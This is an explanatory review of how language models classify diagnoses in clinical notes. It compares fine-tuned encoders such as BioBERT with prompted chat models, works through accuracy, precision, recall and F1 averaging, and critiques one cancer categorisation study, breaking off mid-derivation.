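# How reliable are large language models at classifying diagnoses in clinical notes? Error types, evaluation design and the limits of accuracy figures

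## What does it mean for a language model to classify a diagnosis in a clinical note?

Clinical free text is the unstructured writing in health records, including progress notes, radiology and pathology reports, discharge summaries, and the short diagnosis entries that staff type into a form. It contains information missing from structured fields such as diagnosis codes and laboratory values. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, a November 2026 benchmark of 46 models, describes this text as long, disorganised and padded with copied passages. Hospitals need to sort it into categories for billing, and researchers need to do the same to find patients with a given disease. Sorting notes by hand is slow, so both have turned to language models, which are programs that learn patterns of wording from very large amounts of text.

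Classifying a diagnosis here means assigning one or more labels, from a list fixed in advance, to a clinical note or the patient it describes. Most of this work uses two kinds of model. A prompted model is a general large language model, like those behind ChatGPT, that is given instructions and sometimes a few examples but no further training on the task. A fine-tuned encoder is a smaller model, such as BioBERT, that developers have trained on labelled examples of the task. Sakai and Lam (2026), in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification*, reviewed 65 studies published between 2020 and September 2024, most of them on clinical notes. Fine-tuning was the main method in 35 of the studies and prompting in 17.

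### Recording a diagnosis and making one

When a radiologist writes "consolidation in the right lower lobe, consistent with pneumonia", a model that labels the report "pneumonia" is recording a diagnosis that the note already supports. But a doctor who sees a feverish, coughing patient before any X-ray has to make the diagnosis, which means deciding what to ask, what to test and when the evidence is enough.

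Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) gives a prominent example of making a diagnosis. MAI-DxO, a system that directs a language model to ask questions and order tests in simulated cases, identified the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex published cases, against 36% for physicians who could consult textbooks and online references. A hospital can infer very little from that figure about how well the same system would label its notes. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* that each case opens with a summary of two or three sentences, while a separate language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only on request. The difficulty therefore lies in working out what to look for. A model classifying a note already has the text, and must determine from the wording whether "pneumonia" refers to this patient,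 is current and is stated as fact.

The scoring also differs. Nori and colleagues counted a diagnosis that named the right disease as correct even if it left out a secondary qualifier, because treatment would stay largely the same. A billing code can depend on that qualifier.

Researchers who study how diagnoses are made sometimes delete the sentences that a note classifier looks for. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (October 2025) removed every definitive diagnostic statement from the patients' records, kept the descriptive findings, and asked seven models for the ten most likely diagnoses. The task would have been closer to reading comprehension if those statements had been left in.

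A note may list insulin and a high blood sugar without using the word "diabetes". Whether "diabetes" is the right label for that note depends on the rules the annotators followed, so readers can't interpret a study's score unless the study states those rules.

### What goes in and what comes out

The input can be as short as a diagnosis entry of a few words, often abbreviated. A radiology report is longer but still has one subject, and some studies classify it sentence by sentence. Doctors write a discharge summary at the end of a hospital stay to cover everything that happened. In MIMIC-III, a public collection of US hospital records that many studies use, discharge summaries average 2,740 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the longest has 18,429, according to *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding* (2021). Many summaries have a section that lists the discharge diagnoses. All 125,820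 summaries in *Model selection meets clinical semantics* (2025) had one, and it was the primary basis for the codes. A whole patient record contains many documents, perhaps written over years, and they may contradict one another as doctors suspect diagnoses and later drop them.

The output takes one of three forms:

- **Yes or no for one condition.** Does this note show that the patient has pneumonia? Researchers call this binary classification.
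- **One category from a list.** Which of these cancer types does the entry name? This is multiclass classification, and it forces a single answer even where a note mentions two conditions.
- **Many codes at once.** Which of several thousand codes apply to this hospital stay? This is multilabel classification, in which the number of correct answers varies from note to note.

Billing codes are the usual example of the multilabel form. US hospitals code diagnoses in ICD-10-CM, the *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision, Clinical Modification*, which has more than 70,000 codes. The first three characters give a broad category and later characters add detail. For example, I50 is heart failure and I50.21 is acute systolic heart failure. A model can be right about the category and wrong about the full code. The MIMIC-III summaries have codes from the older ICD-9 system, with an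 average of about 13 per summary.

### How a fine-tuned encoder produces a label

The encoders used in this field derive from BERT, which Google researchers released in 2018. BERT turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) and does not write text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the steps, which are easy to follow on a one-line report such as "No evidence of pneumonia".

A tokeniser first splits the line into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 and adds a special classification marker at the front. The model then gives each token a vector, 768 numbers long in the smaller version of BERT, that encodes the token's identity and position. Twelve layers update these vectors in turn. In each layer, a token's new vector draws on all the other tokens, on both sides, so the final vector for "pneumonia" can reflect the "no" before it. The layers update the marker's vector in the same way,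 and its final version summarises the whole text.

A small classification layer turns this summary into an answer. For $K$ categories it holds $K$ rows of weights, and multiplying the summary vector by row $k$ gives a score $z_k$ for category $k$. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores are 2 for heart failure, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), they become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the program reports heart failure. When a note can have several codes, developers usually compute a separate yes-or-no probability for each code and accept those above a cut-off such as 0.5.

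The weights come from two rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words in unlabelled text, which teaches it a good deal about language but nothing about the categories. Devlin and colleagues note that the marker's vector is not a meaningful representation of the text at this stage. It becomes one during fine-tuning, when developers run labelled notes through the model, compare its probabilities with the correct labels, and adjust all the weights to make those labels more probable.

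So an encoder needs labelled notes, often thousands of them, before it is useful. In *Towards BERT-based Automatic ICD Coding*, the training set for just the 50 most frequent codes held 8,067 discharge summaries. One test in *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) used a smaller set of 2,270 notes, labelled for 14 conditions and patient characteristics, but two experts had to read every note. If a hospital wants to add a fifteenth category, someone must label notes for it and train the model again.

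Compressing a long text into one vector can also discard information. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites experiments in which other tokens and earlier layers held useful information that the marker's final vector had lost.

### How a prompted model produces a label

A prompted model generates text one token at a time, and each token depends only on the tokens before it. Nobody has trained it on the hospital's categories, so the prompt has to describe the task and include the note.

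*Classification of psychiatry clinical notes by diagnosis*, a July 2025 study, used ChatGPT 4.0 on 1,000 notes with a typical prompt, which contained a role for the model to adopt, the aim of the task, the steps to follow, and correct examples. The prompt in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, from September 2026, has stricter rules for the output. The model must return one line of JSON (a text format of named fields and values), write 1 for a positive statement and 0 for a negative one, and skip any item that is uncertain or not mentioned in the note.

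The model replies in text, so a separate program has to find the answer and match it to an allowed label. "Pneumonia" is easy to match, but "Likely community-acquired pneumonia, though effusion cannot be excluded" requires a rule, and the researcher who writes that rule is making part of the classification decision.

A prompted model is attractive because it needs no labelled notes for training. Sakai and Lam describe prompts with no examples (zero-shot) and prompts with typically one to five (few-shot). Testing still requires labelled notes, and a team that tries several prompts needs one labelled set to choose among them and another for the final score. Developers can also fine-tune a generative model on labelled notes, but it still answers in words that a program must parse.

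### Where the machinery breaks

Some errors occur because part of the note is missing from the model's input or because the model's answer is left out of the results table, and these have nothing to do with medical language.

The original BERT models accept at most 512 tokens, less than a fifth of an average MIMIC-III discharge summary. Keeping only the beginning of a summary will often cut off the list of diagnoses, which tends to come near the end. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026), which predicted deaths rather than diagnoses, had to shorten about half of its discharge summaries and kept the first 2,000 and last 1,000 tokens because the final part usually holds the diagnoses. *Model selection meets clinical semantics* used a limit of 2,048 tokens, which covered about 85% of the training summaries in full, and cut the least important sections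 of the others first. Sakai and Lam describe a team that split long summaries into 512-token chunks, classified each chunk and combined the results. Splitting a summary this way can put a diagnosis in one chunk and the sentence that rules it out in the next.

Newer encoders can process longer inputs. BioClinical ModernBERT, which Sounack and colleagues released in June 2025, accepts up to 8,192 tokens, enough for most single documents but not for a patient's whole record.

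Prompted models add failures at the output end. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), a study of billing codes from doctors' notes, many models returned malformed JSON or surrounded it with conversational text, and one family sometimes left out commas, which made the reply unreadable to the parser. How often this happens varies widely:

- In *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025), a program could parse about 81% of the replies from models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and 90% from models with 14 billion. Longer notes did worse.
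- *Context-Aware Sentence Classification of Radiology Reports Using Synthetic Data*, from April 2026, gives failure rates between 0.55% and 7.48% for five small generative models. The three BERT-style classifiers in the same comparison had none, since an encoder of this type always returns a label.
- Length limits apply to answers as well. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026), 2,249 of 11,691 replies from fine-tuned generative models ran into a 900-token cap. The researchers' software repaired nearly all the broken ones, but a repair cannot restore items that the model had not yet written. With a larger allowance, only 98 replies hit the limit.

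Most of this is fixable. The billing-code team found that software which forces the reply into a fixed structure was highly effective. Such software guarantees only the form of the answer, so a perfectly formed reply can still contain the wrong diagnosis. Truncated input is arguably a worse fault than an unreadable reply, which is easy to notice, because a model that received half a note returns a label that looks like any other.

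Researchers also disagree about how to score replies they cannot parse. The Japanese study counted them as empty answers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of non-medical documents, counts them as errors, which mixes classification mistakes with failures to follow the required format. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) left them out of the F1 score, though they made up at most 2.7% of replies. The choice can change a result by several points. For example, a model that labels 90 notes correctly, labels 6 wrongly and returns 4 unreadable replies has an accuracy of 90% if those 4 count as errors and about 94% if they are left out.

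### Counting right and wrong answers

To score a model, researchers compare its labels with a reference standard, the labels that they treat as correct and that usually come from human readers or existing codes. The comparison fits in a confusion matrix. Here is an invented one for 100 notes, each with exactly one main diagnosis:

| Reference standard | Model: heart failure | Model: pneumonia | Model: pulmonary embolism | Total |
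|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Pneumonia | 4 | 24 | 2 | 30 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 32 | 8 | 100 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. Accuracy is their share of all notes: (54 + 24 + 6) / 100, or 84%.

The other measures take one category at a time and treat it as a yes-or-no question. For pulmonary embolism, the model found 6 of the true cases (true positives, TP) and missed 4 (false negatives, FN). It applied the label wrongly to 2 notes (false positives, FP) and correctly withheld it from the other 88 (true negatives, TN). Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that the model finds:

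$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{6}{10} = 0.60$$

Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of the model's positive labels that are correct:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{6}{8} = 0.75$$

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN} = \frac{12}{18} \approx 0.67$$

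The F1 score is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets an F1 of 0.18, where an ordinary average would give 0.5. Unlike F1, accuracy includes true negatives. For this yes-or-no question, accuracy is (6 + 88) / 100, or 94%, even though the model missed four of the ten embolisms.

The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.90 for heart failure and 0.77 for pneumonia. There are three common ways to merge the category scores into one. The macro average counts each category equally, and the weighted average counts each in proportion to its number of true cases, $n_k$ out of $N$:

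$$\text{macro } F_1 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_{1,k} = \frac{0.90+0.77+0.67}{3} \approx 0.78$$

$$\text{weighted } F_1 = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}F_{1,k} = 0.6(0.90)+0.3(0.77)+0.1(0.67) \approx 0.84$$

The micro average pools all the decisions before it computes anything. Over the three categories there are 84 true positives, 16 false positives and 16 false negatives:

$$\text{micro } F_1 = \frac{2\sum_k TP_k}{2\sum_k TP_k+\sum_k FP_k+\sum_k FN_k} = \frac{168}{200} = 0.84$$

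When every note has one true label and receives one predicted label, as here, micro F1 always equals accuracy. In multilabel coding it generally does not, because a model can assign too many codes or too few. Precision and recall help distinguish these errors. *Extracting Cardiorespiratory Symptoms From Clinical Notes Using Open-Weight Large Language Models*, a May 2026 study, tested gpt-oss-120B and Llama 3.3-70B on 500 notes, scoring only the first three characters of each ICD-10-CM code. Micro F1 was 0.87 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.69 for Llama. Their recall was almost the same, at 0.84 and 0.83. The gap came from precision, which was 0.90 for gpt-oss-120B and 0.59 for Llama, meaning that about four in ten of the codes Llama assigned were wrong.

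Published studies average their scores in different ways. Sounack and colleagues report weighted F1 for their classification tasks. The patient-inquiry researchers chose macro F1 because the most urgent categories were also small, and a weighted score would have given them less weight. The overall figure in the Japanese infectious-disease study pools decisions within each of nine clinical categories, then averages the categories equally, excluding any without a positive case.

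## Do general chat models classify medical text better than smaller specialised models?

The answer depends mainly on how many labelled examples the smaller model has to learn from. Fine-tuned encoders have often beaten prompted chat models on well-defined tasks with at least a few hundred labelled examples. In 2023, for example, a fine-tuned BioBERT beat GPT-4 by a wide margin. Prompted models tend to win when labels are scarce or some categories are very rare. They have improved a lot since 2023, so results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are a poor guide to today's gap.

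### GPT-4 against BioBERT in 2023

*Evaluation of ChatGPT Family of Models for Biomedical Reasoning and Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with BioBERT and a much simpler word-counting method. The researchers could not send patient records to OpenAI's public service, so they used sentences from medical research papers in place of clinical notes.

Their first dataset, HealthAdvice, has more than 10,000 sentences, each labelled as no advice, weak advice or strong advice. For example, a sentence telling pregnant women with a certain blood-sugar result to have a further test is strong advice. Chen and colleagues split this dataset into three tasks by the source of the sentences: discussion sections (3,932 sentences), unstructured abstracts (934) and structured abstracts, which have headings (5,982). The second dataset, CausalRelation, has 3,061 sentences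 from the conclusions of abstracts, each labelled as direct causation, conditional causation (a causal claim with a hedge such as "may"), correlation or no relationship.

The researchers set aside 20% of each dataset for development and tested on the other 80%. They trained BioBERT and the word-counting method on the development sentences. For the GPT models, they used the same sentences to choose among prompts and to supply examples.

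The prompts contained no example, one example, or one for each category. Each version came with and without chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In the chain-of-thought versions, any example included reasoning written by a researcher. Five researchers each wrote two prompts for the no-example setting, and in every setting the prompt that did best on the development sentences was used in the test. GPT-4 was expensive, so the team tried it only with the simplest and most elaborate prompts.

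The word-counting method, called bag-of-words, ignores word order. It records which words a sentence contains, gives more weight to unusual ones, and passes the result to logistic regression, a standard statistical classifier. These are the macro F1 scores:

| Model and setting | Advice, discussion sections | Advice, unstructured abstracts | Advice, structured abstracts | Causal relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
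| GPT-4, no examples | 0.509 | 0.478 | 0.517 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4, one example per category with chain-of-thought | 0.648 | 0.712 | 0.770 | 0.682 |
| Bag-of-words, full development set | 0.593 | 0.640 | 0.753 | 0.675 |
| BioBERT, 20% of development set | 0.682 | 0.787 | 0.791 | 0.597 |
| BioBERT, 50% of development set | 0.703 | 0.810 | 0.864 | 0.760 |
| BioBERT, full development set | 0.800 | 0.821 | 0.902 | 0.851 |

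When trained on its full training set, BioBERT scored 0.11 to 0.17 higher on every task than GPT-4 with its better prompt. A bag-of-words model did about as well as GPT-4, and the difference between their average scores was not statistically significant.

The difference in time was much larger. The journal version, *Evaluating the ChatGPT family of models for biomedical reasoning and classification* (2024), reports 78 hours to reach the best GPT results, 0.078 hours (under five minutes) for BioBERT and 0.008 hours (about half a minute) for bag-of-words. But most of the 78 hours was spent waiting for replies, at about four seconds per query for the elaborate prompts. The preprint's appendix estimates that a machine handling 512 queries at once, with a prompt that worked first time, would need only about 74 seconds of running time. The totals also leave out the work of labelling the development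 sentences, which other researchers had already done. A hospital starting with unlabelled notes would have to pay for that work.

GPT-3.5 was very sensitive to the choice of example in the prompt. In one test with a single chain-of-thought example, macro F1 on structured abstracts was 0.552 when the example showed a sentence without advice and 0.381 when it showed weak advice. Adding examples did not reliably help. Without chain-of-thought, the ChatGPT version's macro F1 on unstructured abstracts fell from 0.554 with one example to 0.243 with three.

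Chen and colleagues then examined 100 of GPT-4's errors from each dataset and found two common patterns:

- GPT-4 often reasoned from one keyword. It labelled a sentence as strong advice because the word "importance" appeared in it, for instance, when the reference label was weak advice.
- It also found advice or a relationship where there was none. One sentence suggested that future studies should try to replicate the findings. GPT-4 called this strong advice because "should" is a directive. But HealthAdvice covers clinical and policy recommendations, and a suggestion to other researchers is neither.

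### How far the result applies to clinical notes

Chen and colleagues expected similar results on clinical data but said this would need testing. I think part of the result carries over, but not the scores.

The finding that carries over to diagnosis classification is about labels whose meaning depends on local rules. The HealthAdvice prompts named the three categories without defining them, so GPT-4 had to classify sentences without being told where the annotators had drawn the line between weak and strong advice. BioBERT could learn that line from hundreds of labelled sentences. Hospitals also have such rules, for instance on whether to count a cancer that a patient had ten years ago.

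The scores may not carry over to clinical notes. Sentences from published papers are short, edited and grammatical, while many clinical notes are long and untidy, and an encoder with a short input limit may lose part of them. Clinical categories should also be easier for a prompted model, because "pneumonia", unlike "weak advice", has a standard meaning and appears many times in a general model's training text.

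Some of the scores are also based on very few sentences. Only 16 of the 934 sentences from unstructured abstracts contain strong advice, so about 13 were in the test portion. Macro F1 gives that category a third of the weight, so a few different answers could move the score by several points.

### Pathology reports, where GPT-4 did better

In *A comparative study of zero-shot inference with large language models*, Sushil, Zack and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on 769 breast cancer pathology reports from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). They could use real patient documents because their version of GPT-4 complied with US health-privacy law. They defined 13 classification tasks, including the tumour's grade, its hormone receptors, whether cancer had reached the lymph nodes, and the margin (the distance between the tumour and the edge of the removed tissue).

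GPT-4 received instructions but no examples, and answered all 13 questions in one reply. The researchers trained three other kinds of model on 570 of the reports, used 99 to tune them, and kept 100 for the test. Average macro F1 across the 13 tasks was:

| Model | How it worked | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Prompt without examples | 0.83 |
| LSTM with attention | An older type of neural network that reads words in order, trained on the reports | 0.75 |
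| Random forest | A combination of many decision trees, trained on the reports | 0.61 |
| UCSF-BERT | An encoder pretrained on 75 million UCSF notes, then fine-tuned on the reports | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompt without examples | 0.53 |

GPT-4's lead over the LSTM was statistically significant for only two of the 13 tasks, margins and oestrogen receptor status. On the other 11, GPT-4 is better described as matching the LSTM, which was trained on 570 expert-labelled reports. GPT-3.5 did worse than every trained model, so the result depended heavily on which chat model the researchers used.

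Many of GPT-4's mistakes involved local rules, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. It confused reports that gave no information about lymph nodes with reports that found no cancer in the nodes. When a report gave only a nuclear grade, which describes the cell nuclei, GPT-4 presented it as the grade of the whole tumour. It also had trouble when a report listed several margins and the annotators wanted the category of the closest one.

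### Why the two studies disagree

Sushil and colleagues attribute UCSF-BERT's weak performance to the small training set and the imbalance between categories. "Unknown" was the most common answer in 8 of the 13 tasks, so 570 reports may contain only a handful of examples of a rare category for a trained model to learn from. GPT-4 did not learn from the reports, so the imbalance harmed it much less. This fits the result for margins, where the training data were very unbalanced and GPT-4 had one of its two clear wins.

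Earlier work is consistent with this. Sushil and colleagues cite studies in which models prompted without examples matched or beat fine-tuned ones on biomedical datasets with fewer than 1,000 training examples. *Bioinformatics and biomedical informatics with ChatGPT*, a 2024 review, also concludes that prompted models do better when there isn't enough labelled training data.

But fewer than 1,000 examples can be enough. Chen and colleagues also trained BioBERT on parts of the development set, and I estimated the number of sentences in each part from the dataset sizes. BioBERT overtook the best GPT result with about 160 sentences for discussion sections and about 240 for structured abstracts. For causal relations, about 120 sentences were too few and about 310 were enough. For unstructured abstracts, about 37 were enough, but I would put little weight on that result because a proportionate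 sample of that size would include only about two sentences containing advice.

BioBERT needed fewer labelled sentences than UCSF-BERT had labelled reports, yet it did much better relative to GPT-4. Text length probably explains some of this. Each label in Chen and colleagues' data applies to one sentence, so most of the words the model sees bear on the answer. The median pathology report has 560 words, and the answer to any one question may lie in a few of them. BERT's usual 512-token limit would also cut off the end of many reports, though Sushil and colleagues don't give this as a cause.

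The number of labelled texts is therefore not very informative by itself. The number of examples in the rarest category of interest and the amount of other text around the relevant words matter more.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Counting published studies does not settle the question for current models. In the review by Sakai and Lam, about twice as many studies relied on fine-tuning as on prompting. But the review records the best-performing method within each study, so a study that tried only fine-tuning counts in favour of fine-tuning. Encoders had also been available for longer, and the search for papers ended in September 2024. The review found that large language models consistently beat traditional machine learning, but it counts BERT as a large language model, so this finding doesn't show whether chat models beat smaller specialised ones. The finding fits poorly with one of the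 included studies, by Chen and colleagues, in which bag-of-words did as well as GPT-4.

#### GPT-5.2 on multiple sclerosis notes

*Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model* (Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers, 2026) reports a more useful test. The task was to identify which of 17 symptoms and signs, such as weakness, tremor or falls, were recorded in each of 100 progress notes of patients with multiple sclerosis at one Chicago hospital. These are findings rather than diagnoses, but the work is similar.

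A pre-medical student and a senior neurologist labelled the notes independently. They agreed on 1,535 of the 1,700 decisions, and the neurologist settled the rest. GPT-5.2, in its December 2025 version, received written definitions of the 17 categories and no examples. Llama-3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a local computer, received the same definitions. The researchers also fine-tuned BioClinical ModernBERT, the long-input encoder from 2025, in five rounds, each time training on 80 notes and testing on the other 20. The macro averages were:

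| Annotator or model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurologist | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Student | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

GPT-5.2 scored about as well as the student and nearly as well as the neurologist, who had an advantage from having settled the disagreements. GPT-5.2 missed fewer findings than either person but added more that were not in the reference standard.

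Hier and colleagues reviewed the 83 findings that GPT-5.2 had apparently added by mistake and judged that 45 were probably correct but missed by the human annotators. Another 16 were misread negations, such as recording ataxia (poor coordination) from the words "No ataxia". The remaining 22 came from weak or indirect evidence, the patient's past, or a drug the patient was taking. Counting the 45 as correct raises precision over all the pooled decisions from 0.76 to about 0.89. This is probably too generous, because the researchers didn't also review the 22 findings that GPT-5.2 missed.

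The encoder's score is very weak evidence about encoders in general. By the neurologist's count, 10 of the 17 findings each appeared in fewer than ten of the 100 notes, so the encoder sometimes had only three or four positive examples to learn from. Its micro F1 was higher, at 0.46, because micro averages depend more on the common findings. Hier and colleagues warn against treating the result as a definitive test of trained encoders.

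#### A fine-tuned model on German emergency notes

In *Optimized BERT-based NLP outperforms zero-shot methods for automated symptom detection*, Diaz Ochoa, Layer and colleagues (2025) got the opposite ranking with only slightly more labelled text. They annotated 150 patient histories from the emergency department of a hospital in Stuttgart, marking the words for symptoms, body parts and negations. They then fine-tuned BioGottBERT, an encoder pretrained on German biomedical text. They compared it with two models that had no training on the task: GLiNER, a small model that searches a text for whatever types of item the user names, and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct, a general model with 12 billion parameters.

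For symptoms, BioGottBERT had an F1 of 0.84, GLiNER 0.66 and Mistral 0.45. The gap was wider for negations, at 0.84, 0.35 and 0.25.

This does not contradict the multiple sclerosis study, partly because the prompted model in that study was a small general model from 2024. The hospital's data protection rules required all the models to run on its own servers, and Diaz Ochoa and colleagues expect that a larger model would have done better. The study shows that a fine-tuned encoder can beat a small general model, but not how the encoder would compare with GPT-5.2.

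The second reason is the form of the labels. Each symptom the annotators marked in a German history is a separate training example, with its exact position in the text. A multiple sclerosis note provides only 17 yes-or-no answers for more than 600 words, and the encoder has to learn which words led to each answer. I expect an encoder to learn much more from 150 texts with marked words than from 80 notes labelled only as a whole. The German test was small, though, because the researchers held back 15% of the histories, about 22, for validation.

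#### The newest models

*Decoding Complications*, from November 2026, tested several recent models on free-text entries in stroke registries, which are databases of stroke patients and their treatment. The models chose from 89 detailed categories covering complications, clinical findings and other illnesses. With the first version of the prompt, F1 was 88.9% for GPT-5.4, 88.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 87.2% for Qwen 3.5 27B, an open model. MedGemma 27B, a model of the same size that Google adapted for medicine, reached 64.4%.

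A revised prompt raised GPT-5.4 to 92.4% and Qwen to 91.0%. These scores come from the development entries, so they could be too high. On 300 held-out entries, GPT-5.4's labels scored 96.5% against a consensus of two clinicians, but this score is weighted differently, so it isn't directly comparable with the 92.4%.

This benchmark compares prompted models with each other, and recent comparisons with trained models mostly use other kinds of text. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, tested GPT-5 on research papers and compared it with published scores for fine-tuned models. GPT-5 narrowed the gap but still scored lower. With five examples in the prompt, its F1 for finding chemical names was 0.874, against 0.950 for the best fine-tuned system, and for disease names it was 0.691, against 0.909. Both tasks require the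 model to mark the exact words, which general models are worse at than choosing a label for a document.

*CLIN-LLM*, from August 2026, also reports a better result for the encoder. On symptom descriptions, each labelled with a disease, BioClinicalBERT had an F1 of 93.1% and GPT-5, given no examples, had 85.5%. This task is closer to making a diagnosis than to finding one in a note.

I haven't found a test that compares one of the newest prompted models with a well-trained encoder on the same large set of clinical notes, so I can't say how much of BioBERT's earlier lead remains.

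### When each kind of model wins

A fine-tuned encoder is likely to be the better choice when the categories are stable, there is a lot of text, and each category has enough labelled examples. For document classification, Hou and colleagues recommend prompting while labels are scarce or the categories are still changing, and fine-tuned BERT models once the categories settle and the volume grows. They found the BERT models cheaper to run and more consistent.

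A prompted general model is likely to classify better than a smaller specialised one when there are few labelled notes, when important categories are rare, or when the relevant words are scattered through a long document. It is also more likely to do better when each label has its standard medical meaning or can be defined briefly in writing. The instructions for GPT-5.2 included such definitions, but those for GPT-4 in the HealthAdvice test did not. This difference and three years of progress in the models may explain some of the gap between the two results.

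Privacy rules used to be a strong reason to choose encoders, because a hospital can run one on its own computers. They are a weaker reason now that a hospital with suitable hardware can also run Qwen 3.5 27B locally, which scored within two percentage points of GPT-5.4 on the stroke entries. MedGemma's result suggests that a medical label is a poor reason to choose a local model.

Some tasks need neither kind of model. *Extracting structured data from unstructured breast imaging reports with transformer-based models* (January 2026) trained several models to fill in 19 fields from each report. Bag-of-words was right every time for the type of report and for whether the patient had a breast prosthesis, which can be identified from a few words. It reached only 80% for the BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks, while BioBERT reached 97%. The test set was small,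 with 64 to 70 reports for each of these fields, but a team could run the same check on its own notes in minutes.

A third option is to fine-tune a large generative model. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* compared all three approaches on the same case reports, using the task of finding items in 113 categories. The best prompted model without fine-tuning had an F1 of 0.34. Two BERT models trained on 1,672 sentences scored 0.84. Generative models with at least 13 billion parameters scored between 0.88 and 0.91 after training on the same sentences, provided they had enough room to finish their answers. The smallest generative model, with 1.8 billion parameters, only matched the BERT models. Medical versions of the larger models had no consistent advantage over general ones.

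In that study, training on the task made far more difference than the type of model. The larger models scored 0.04 to 0.07 higher than BERT, but running them took two to four 48-gigabyte graphics processors. Whether the gain justifies the extra hardware depends on how many notes a hospital classifies and the consequences of an error.

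## What does a close reading of one cancer study reveal?

Hashtarkhani, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer Diagnosis Categorization in Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested BioBERT and four prompted models on short cancer diagnoses from a hospital in Knoxville, Tennessee. The two best models, BioBERT and GPT-4o, each correctly categorized about 82% of free-text entries and 91% of code descriptions. The researchers concluded that performance appeared good enough for administrative and research use.

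The published data support a narrower conclusion. Most of the listed errors involve metastases, benign tumours and entries with too little information. Accuracy was calculated over distinct wordings, not patients, and the article is inconsistent about which of the two models did better on free text. All four prompted models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but tests of newer models could have the same design and reporting problems.

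### The patients, the entries and the categories

The team wanted to predict which patients would miss radiation therapy sessions, and it needed each patient's cancer type to do so. Its dataset covers 3,456 patients with records from 2017 to 2021. For 720 of them, the hospital had no ICD code, only text that staff had typed into a treatment plan form.

Many patients' diagnoses are worded identically, so the researchers reduced the records to 762 distinct diagnoses. Of these, 326 are code descriptions, the official text for an ICD code, such as "Malignant neoplasm of glottis" (a cancer of the larynx). The other 436 are free-text entries, which range from clear phrases such as "66-year-old male with metastatic esophageal adenocarcinoma" to entries as short as "b/1 GBM", where GBM stands for glioblastoma, a brain cancer.

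Two oncologists on the team helped define 14 categories. Eleven name a part of the body or a type of tissue, such as breast, prostate or central nervous system. The other three apply regardless of location. "Benign" covers every benign tumour, "Metastasis" covers cancer that has spread from where it began, and "Unknown" is for entries with too little information.

The prompt listed the categories, and the model had to reply with the exact name of one. It had to use "Benign" for a benign tumour, "Unknown" if nothing matched, and the closest category if several overlapped. The prompt had no rule for metastasis. A program then matched each reply to a category, by similar spelling if necessary, and the two oncologists reviewed the results.

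### Nearly equal accuracy, unequal F1

These are the main results, in per cent:

| Model | Code descriptions: accuracy | Code descriptions: F1 | Free text: accuracy | Free text: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 90.8 | 84.2 | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 71.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 88.9 | 61.6 | 75.9 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 81.0 | 70.2 | 64.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 77.6 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 43.9 |

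The abstract describes GPT-4o's free-text accuracy as slightly higher than BioBERT's. The gap is 0.3 percentage points, or about one entry in a set of 436. The 95% confidence intervals are almost identical (78.0 to 85.1 for GPT-4o and 78.0 to 85.3 for BioBERT), so accuracy is no reason to prefer either model.

The F1 gap is much larger, at about 10 points, possibly because BioBERT made more of its mistakes in small categories, but the researchers don't give scores by category. The intervals for F1 also overlap (62.1 to 78.1 for GPT-4o, 53.3 to 69.1 for BioBERT). Because both models labelled the same entries, a paired comparison would have been more sensitive than comparing intervals, but the researchers don't report one.

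It is also unclear what this F1 measures. Hashtarkhani and colleagues call it a "weighted macro" F1, which combines the names of two different averages. Some arithmetic rules out an ordinary weighted average over the distinct entries. Let $A$ be accuracy, $n_k$ the number of entries that belong to category $k$, $p_k$ the number that the model puts there, and $N$ the total. Then

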